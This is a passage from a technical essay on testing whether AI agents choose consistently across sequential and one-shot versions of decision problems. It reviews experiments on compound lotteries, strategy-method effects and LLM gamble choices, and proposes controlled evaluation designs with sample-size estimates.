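An evaluator who tested only *p* = 0.5 would find a small effect, although the higher price affects the odds equally in every row. The point of indifference is a more useful measure of this effect. It falls from a 0.70 chance of success to about 0.64, so the 7 extra units make the agent accept a method that is about 6 percentage points less likely to work.

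A crossed design also needs fewer runs, because each run contributes to several comparisons. But testing whether the sunk-cost effect is 10 points larger when the agent paid still takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of 10 points.

The same design can test the explanations for the conflicting results. In some runs, the prompt can state *p*, and in others the agent can estimate it from a log of past jobs. The evaluator should ask for that estimate in a forked copy to check that the agent's beliefs are the same at both prices. In another set of runs, the agent can recommend a method to a colleague instead of running one itself. If the sunk-cost effect appears only when the agent acts, a questionnaire would not detect it.

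## Treating sequential and one-shot versions alike

Evaluators often describe a whole decision problem to a model and ask for one answer, but a deployed agent faces the same problem in stages. Normal-form equivalence requires the agent to choose the same strategy in both cases. If it doesn't, its one-shot answers are a poor guide to how it acts when deployed.

### Comparing a strategy with actual play

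Let *s* be the strategy that the agent picks in the binding one-shot version of a decision tree *T*, and let *s*(*n*) be the option that *s* names for choice point *n*. Let *c*(*T*, *n*) be the option the agent takes at *n* when it plays the tree in stages. The agent satisfies normal-form equivalence if

*c*(*T*, *n*) = *s*(*n*) for every tree *T* and every choice point *n* that *s* can reach.

If the agent's choices vary from run to run, the tester compares proportions instead. Among the sequential runs that reach a given choice point, the proportion in which the agent takes an option should equal the proportion of its one-shot picks that include that option, counting only picked strategies that reach the same point.

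The definition leaves out choice points that the agent's own earlier moves rule out. The Nottingham tree with the early exit that pays £9 with probability 0.25 has two choice points with two options each, which makes four strategies. Two of these begin by taking the exit, so they have the same result. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) notes that experimenters often merge such strategies, which gives the reduced normal form. Merging matters for a language model because a model that picked at random would take the exit half the time from a list of four strategies but a third of the time from a list of three.

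The two versions must also offer the same prospects. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) defines two games as strategically equivalent if their strategies can be matched one to one without changing any player's payoff. If a tester measured payoffs as average winnings, this definition would treat a sure £11.20 as equivalent to a 0.8 chance of £14, which is too loose for a test about risk. Hey and Paradiso's stricter condition requires both versions to offer the same set of probability distributions over final outcomes.

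Only small trees are practical. Ten choice points with two options each give 1,024 strategies before merging, and choosing from a list that long is much harder for a model than making ten simple choices.

### Several versions count as "one-shot"

Problem 2 is the sequential version of the Nottingham problem. A researcher could reasonably call any of the other versions in this table the one-shot version.

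| Version | How the gamble reads | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 2 | You have got through. You can take a 0.8 chance of £14. | |
| Problem 3 | If you get through, you will have a 0.8 chance of £14. | The agent decides before the squares |
| Problem 4 | A draw goes on with probability 0.25. If it does, you have a 0.8 chance of £14. | A lottery in two stages replaces the tree |
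| Multiplied out | £14 with probability 0.2, nothing with probability 0.05, nothing with probability 0.75 | The tester has multiplied the probabilities |
| Problem 5 | £14 with probability 0.2, nothing with probability 0.8 | The two ways of getting nothing become one |

Comparing Problem 2 with Problem 3 measures only the timing gap. Using Problem 4 as the one-shot version instead measures the sum of the timing and frame gaps, and using Problem 5 adds the reduction gap to that sum.

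The same agent can therefore pass or fail depending on the wording. Segal's agent, which replaces each later gamble with its certainty equivalent, passes when compared with Problem 3 or 4 but fails when compared with Problem 5, although it has no difficulty with stages as such. A sophisticated agent with common ratio preferences that multiplies probabilities fails in all of these comparisons, while Machina's back-tracking agent passes in all of them. Cubitt and colleagues note that Machina's procedure agrees with the normal-form approach to decisions.

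Frame independence is the least obvious of the three requirements, because Problems 3 and 4 both ask for a binding choice before any draw. But in Problem 3 the two options share a first draw, so an agent can ignore it and weigh a certain £8 against the gamble. In Problem 4, the draw is part of each option and is harder to ignore. If an agent with common ratio preferences ignores the shared draw in Problem 3, it would be more cautious there than in Problem 4.

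### Bids that fell and rose again

The students' bids in Hey and Paradiso's experiment, for example, show two gaps that nearly cancel. Hey and Paradiso call the version with two lotteries non-sequential, but its instructions describe the gamble as two separate draws, so it matches Problem 4 and the experiment did not test reduction.

The table shows the average bids. The last column gives the average winnings of a player who always gambles.

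| Chance of getting through | Options after that | Choose on arrival | Commit in advance | Two lotteries | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | £4, or a 0.8 chance of £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 | £2.88 |
| 0.6 | £4, or a 0.8 chance of £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 | £3.36 |
| 0.3 | £4, or a 0.2 chance of £45 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 | £2.70 |

The students bid 62–72% more for the two lotteries than for the version with a commitment, so their valuations violated frame independence about as clearly as timing independence. But their bids for the two lotteries differed from their bids for choosing on arrival by only 59p, 6p and 78p. An experimenter who had compared only those two versions would have concluded that students value sequential and one-shot versions alike.

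Neither uncertainty about later wishes nor a dislike of deciding early can explain this pattern, because the students also had to choose between the two lotteries before any draw. The wording may have contributed, since the instructions used "commit" in the commitment version and "choose" in the two-lottery version.

The bids are an imperfect measure of value. In the last problem, students offered an average of £7.77 for a prospect worth £2.70. They may have given too much weight to the 6% chance of a large prize, enjoyed the game itself or misunderstood the auction. There is also some doubt about the data, because the paper reports 40 students but its test statistics correspond to 20 bids for each version. Its summary table also gives the largest prize as £40, while the instructions give £45. The published version, *Preferences over Temporal Frames in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Hey and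 Paradiso, 2006), makes the milder claim that framing affects some people's evaluations.

### One draw or two

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, distinguish reduction of compound lotteries from a second rule, compound independence. An agent satisfies compound independence if it ranks two lotteries the same way on their own as when each is the second stage of a longer lottery, provided the longer lotteries have the same chance of reaching that stage and the same prize otherwise. In the five problems, an agent that satisfies this rule chooses alike in Problems 1 and 4, so the rule covers the first three gaps together. An agent that shows a common ratio effect has violated at least one of the two rules, but the effect alone doesn't identify which.

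Violating reduction is not always a mistake. A person who enjoys the suspense of a second draw has a reason to prefer the sequential version. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed the modern form of expected utility theory, thought the theory could probably accommodate a taste for gambling itself only by giving up reduction.

Harrison and colleagues built their two-stage lotteries around a coin toss for double or nothing. One lottery gave an even chance of $10 or $20, and a result of $10 led to a toss for $20 or nothing, making the overall chance of $20 3/4. One group of 133 people made a single choice for money. Another group of 62 made 40 choices, one of which was drawn at random and paid out. Ten of the 40 pairs consisted of a two-stage lottery and the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. Someone who satisfies reduction is indifferent between them, so the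 researchers expected an even split.

Only 32 of the people with a single choice faced one of these ten pairs. Of these, 19 chose the two-stage lottery and 13 chose the simple one, which is compatible with an even split. Among the people with 40 choices, the share choosing the two-stage lottery ranged from 29% to 79% across the ten pairs, far more variation than chance would produce. Harrison and colleagues concluded that the method of payment had distorted behavior, since drawing one of the 40 choices for payment adds another stage to every lottery.

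The direct comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the two groups may have behaved alike. People with a single choice picked the two-stage lottery 59% of the time, and the others picked it 55% of the time. No more than seven people with a single choice saw any one pair, so their answers could hardly have revealed differences between pairs. Their answers also leaned the same way as those in the larger data set. In the pair where 29% of the larger data set chose the two-stage lottery, one of the five people with a single choice did, and in the pair where 79% chose it, four of five did. The 32 people's answers are about 33 times as probable if they chose at the other group's rates as if they had each tossed a coin.

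A second test paired each of 15 simple lotteries once with a two-stage lottery and once with that lottery's single-stage equivalent. People who treat the two versions alike should choose the simple lottery equally often against each. In the group with 40 choices, the share choosing the simple lottery was lower against the two-stage version in two comparisons, at 39% instead of 87% in one and 63% instead of 89% in the other. The other 13 differences were 15 percentage points or less. Both large shifts favored the two-stage lottery, but the certainty-equivalent account of the common ratio effect works only if people like a gamble less when it has two stages.

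Harrison and colleagues also fitted models of risk preference to both groups, and their verdict depended on the model.

| Assumed theory | One choice per person | 40 choices per person |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility, where people may weight probabilities | No violation (*p* = 0.72) | Violation (*p* < 0.001) |
| Expected utility | Violation (*p* < 0.001) | No violation (*p* = 0.67) |

They prefer the first row because rank-dependent utility fits the data better. For people who made a single choice, however, one of their two tests of fit favored it only marginally (*p* = 0.083). The published version, also called *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (2015), treats the 40-choice condition as the main test and still advises experimenters to consider how the payment method might interact with the preferences they want to measure.

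Even the step from Problem 4 to Problem 5 contains two changes, so the table of wordings has a row between them. Coalescing means treating a lottery the same whether it lists two routes to one prize separately or together. *Reconsidering the common ratio effect* tested the three rules in an experiment and found that compound independence and reduction held, but people systematically violated coalescing. In the Nottingham problem, coalescing affects only the gamble, because the £8 option has only one way to pay nothing. An agent might find the gamble worse when it sees "nothing" twice, even if it multiplies correctly and is indifferent to the number of draws.

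### Stating a strategy before a game

Experiments on games offer more evidence about people. Under the direct response method, subjects make each move as it comes up. Under the strategy method, they state in advance what they would do in every situation, and the experimenter carries out those choices for them. Comparing the two methods resembles comparing Problems 2 and 3, because subjects see the game as a sequence of moves under both.

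Results vary between games. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* cites a survey by the economists Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness of 29 experiments that used both methods. It also points out that a theory that predicts a difference between the methods must treat two games differently even though they have the same reduced normal form. Such a theory is incompatible with the idea that only the available strategies and their payoffs matter.

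*Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) found no significant difference in how often people cooperated under the strategy method and the direct method (*p* = 0.24). The same participants used the strategy method first, so experience could have masked a difference.

In a game, a player who waits to choose learns what another person actually did, and may respond with anger or gratitude that is hard to imagine in advance. The other player may also behave differently under the two methods. A decision tree with chance points but no other players avoids both complications.

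### What studies of language models have varied

No published study appears to have given a language model the same decision tree both in stages and as a one-shot choice between the tree's strategies. The closest studies vary how a gamble is presented, how often the model plays it or how the model has to answer.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles in two formats. One format stated the probabilities, such as a 70% chance of $100. The other listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. The researchers compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent that always chooses the gamble with the higher average payoff.

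Across all conditions, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or above with those of an imaginary agent that maximizes the average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. Replacing probabilities with lists made the choices of all the leading models less like the agent's, moderately for the reasoning models and a great deal for the conversational ones. Most open-weight reasoning models also changed substantially. People's choices became more like the agent's.

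The two formats contained different information. In the paper's example, 15 wins in 20 payoffs represent a 70% chance, but a model that counts them gets 75%. The share of wins in a random list of 20 typically misses a 70% chance by about 10 percentage points, so a model could reasonably choose differently between the two formats. Many models came closer to the imaginary agent when the lists had 100 payoffs instead of 20. The models also read the lists in a single prompt and made one choice, so there were no stages and no plan to keep.

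Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long outdated, whether they would accept gambles played once or played repeatedly. Every gamble gained 750 yuan on average. In the fitted model, GPT-3.5 accepted about 87% of single gambles and 92% of repeated ones, and GPT-4 accepted 74% of single gambles and 87% of repeated ones.

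A consistent agent can give different answers here because repetition changes the prospect. A gamble with an even chance of winning 2,000 yuan or losing 500 loses money half the time if played once, but five plays lose money overall only if all five are losses, which has a 1 in 32 chance. To test normal-form equivalence, a tester could let the model decide before each play whether to continue. The one-shot version would then have to offer complete rules for stopping, such as "stop after the first loss", and not just a package of five plays.

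Models can also answer inconsistently when neither the gambles nor their probabilities change. A preregistered experiment made 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, and in separate calls named a selling price for each. If *a* is the share of choices for the likely prize and *b* is the chance that its price is the higher one, the inconsistency rate is

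*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*.

With *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.35, the disagreement rate is 0.59. The average was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Randomness is not the main cause, although coin tosses would give 50%. Even the most favorable pairing of choices with prices leaves a disagreement rate equal to the difference between *a* and *b*, which averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. In most of the inconsistent cases, the models chose the likely prize but put a higher price on the unlikely one.

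This experiment has no stages either, so it doesn't test timing or frame independence. But it shows that a tester should never measure one version by choices and the other by prices, because the change of task alone could create a gap of 30 points.

*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 144 types of two-player game. It did not compare sequential and one-shot versions of the same game, though parts of it resemble such a comparison. In its sequential form, a model solves several different games in a row, and in its parallel form it solves several at once. In its nested form, a move in the first game limits the options in the second, so the model may have to accept a worse result now for a better one later. The nested form has the structure of a tree, but the researchers did not compare it with a one-shot version in which the model chooses from a list of complete strategies.

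*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compares the safety and efficiency of models that commit to a long plan with those of models that plan only a little way ahead. A fixed series of actions is usually not a complete strategy, because it doesn't specify an action for each possible observation. The two approaches can therefore lead to different results even if the agent's preferences never change.

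### A test that does the arithmetic for the agent

An evaluator can run all five wordings in the table, from Problem 2 to Problem 5, with the same controls as any comparison of the five problems. The prompts need two further precautions.

- Every version asks the agent to "choose", never to "commit", and every binding version states that the choice is final.
- Every version includes the pick of a numbered square. In Problem 4 and the two versions after it, the square only sets the color of the page.

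The evaluator then runs every version with and without a fact sheet. The sheet gives each option's chances both after getting through and from the start. For the gamble, it lists a 0.8 chance of £14 after getting through and a 0.2 chance from the start. The sheet uses the same words each time. In Problem 2, it appears before the squares and again at the choice.

With the sheet, the agent no longer needs to multiply. Suppose the share of gambles rises by 15 points between Problem 4 and Problem 5 without the sheet but by only 4 points with it (invented figures). Most of the gap then came from difficulty with the calculation, and a calculator would help more than any change to the agent's preferences. If the gap stays at 15 points, the agent is responding to the number of draws or to the repeated "nothing", and the multiplied-out version shows which. If a gap appears only with the sheet, the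 sheet has probably drawn the agent's attention to odds it would otherwise have ignored.

Two checks can catch agents that misread a version. In the first, the evaluator forks a copy of the agent after each choice and asks it for the overall chance of winning with each option. Runs with wrong answers belong in a separate row of the results. Discarding them would bias the comparison, because the versions that need more arithmetic would lose more runs. In the second, the evaluator replaces the £8 with a 0.7 chance of £14, which makes the original gamble better in every version. An agent that often picks the worse option in one version has misunderstood it, and differences between its choices there and in other versions should not count as preferences.

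A tree with a single choice point tests only timing, framing and reduction. The tree with the £9 exit tests normal-form equivalence more fully, because the agent makes two moves in stages in the sequential version but picks one of three strategies from a list in the one-shot version. The table keeps the preferences from the original example with the exit.

| Type | Played in stages | Picked from the list |
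|---|---|---|
| Naive | Stays, then takes the £8 | Stay, then gamble |
| Sophisticated | Takes the exit | Stay, then gamble |
| Resolute | Stays, then gambles | Stay, then gamble |

All three types pick the same strategy from the list, so the one-shot version alone cannot distinguish them. The naive and sophisticated agents both violate normal-form equivalence, but at different choice points, so the evaluator should report the whole strategy the agent played and not just whether it matched the one-shot choice. The naive agent's second choice comes after the squares, so the evaluator has to force a green square to observe it.

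Five wordings, each tested with and without the sheet, make ten conditions. About 390 independent answers per condition are enough to detect a 10-point gap between two conditions. To detect whether the sheet reduces a gap by 10 points, the evaluator needs about 780 per condition, or 7,800 in all, because that comparison combines the noise of four conditions instead of two.
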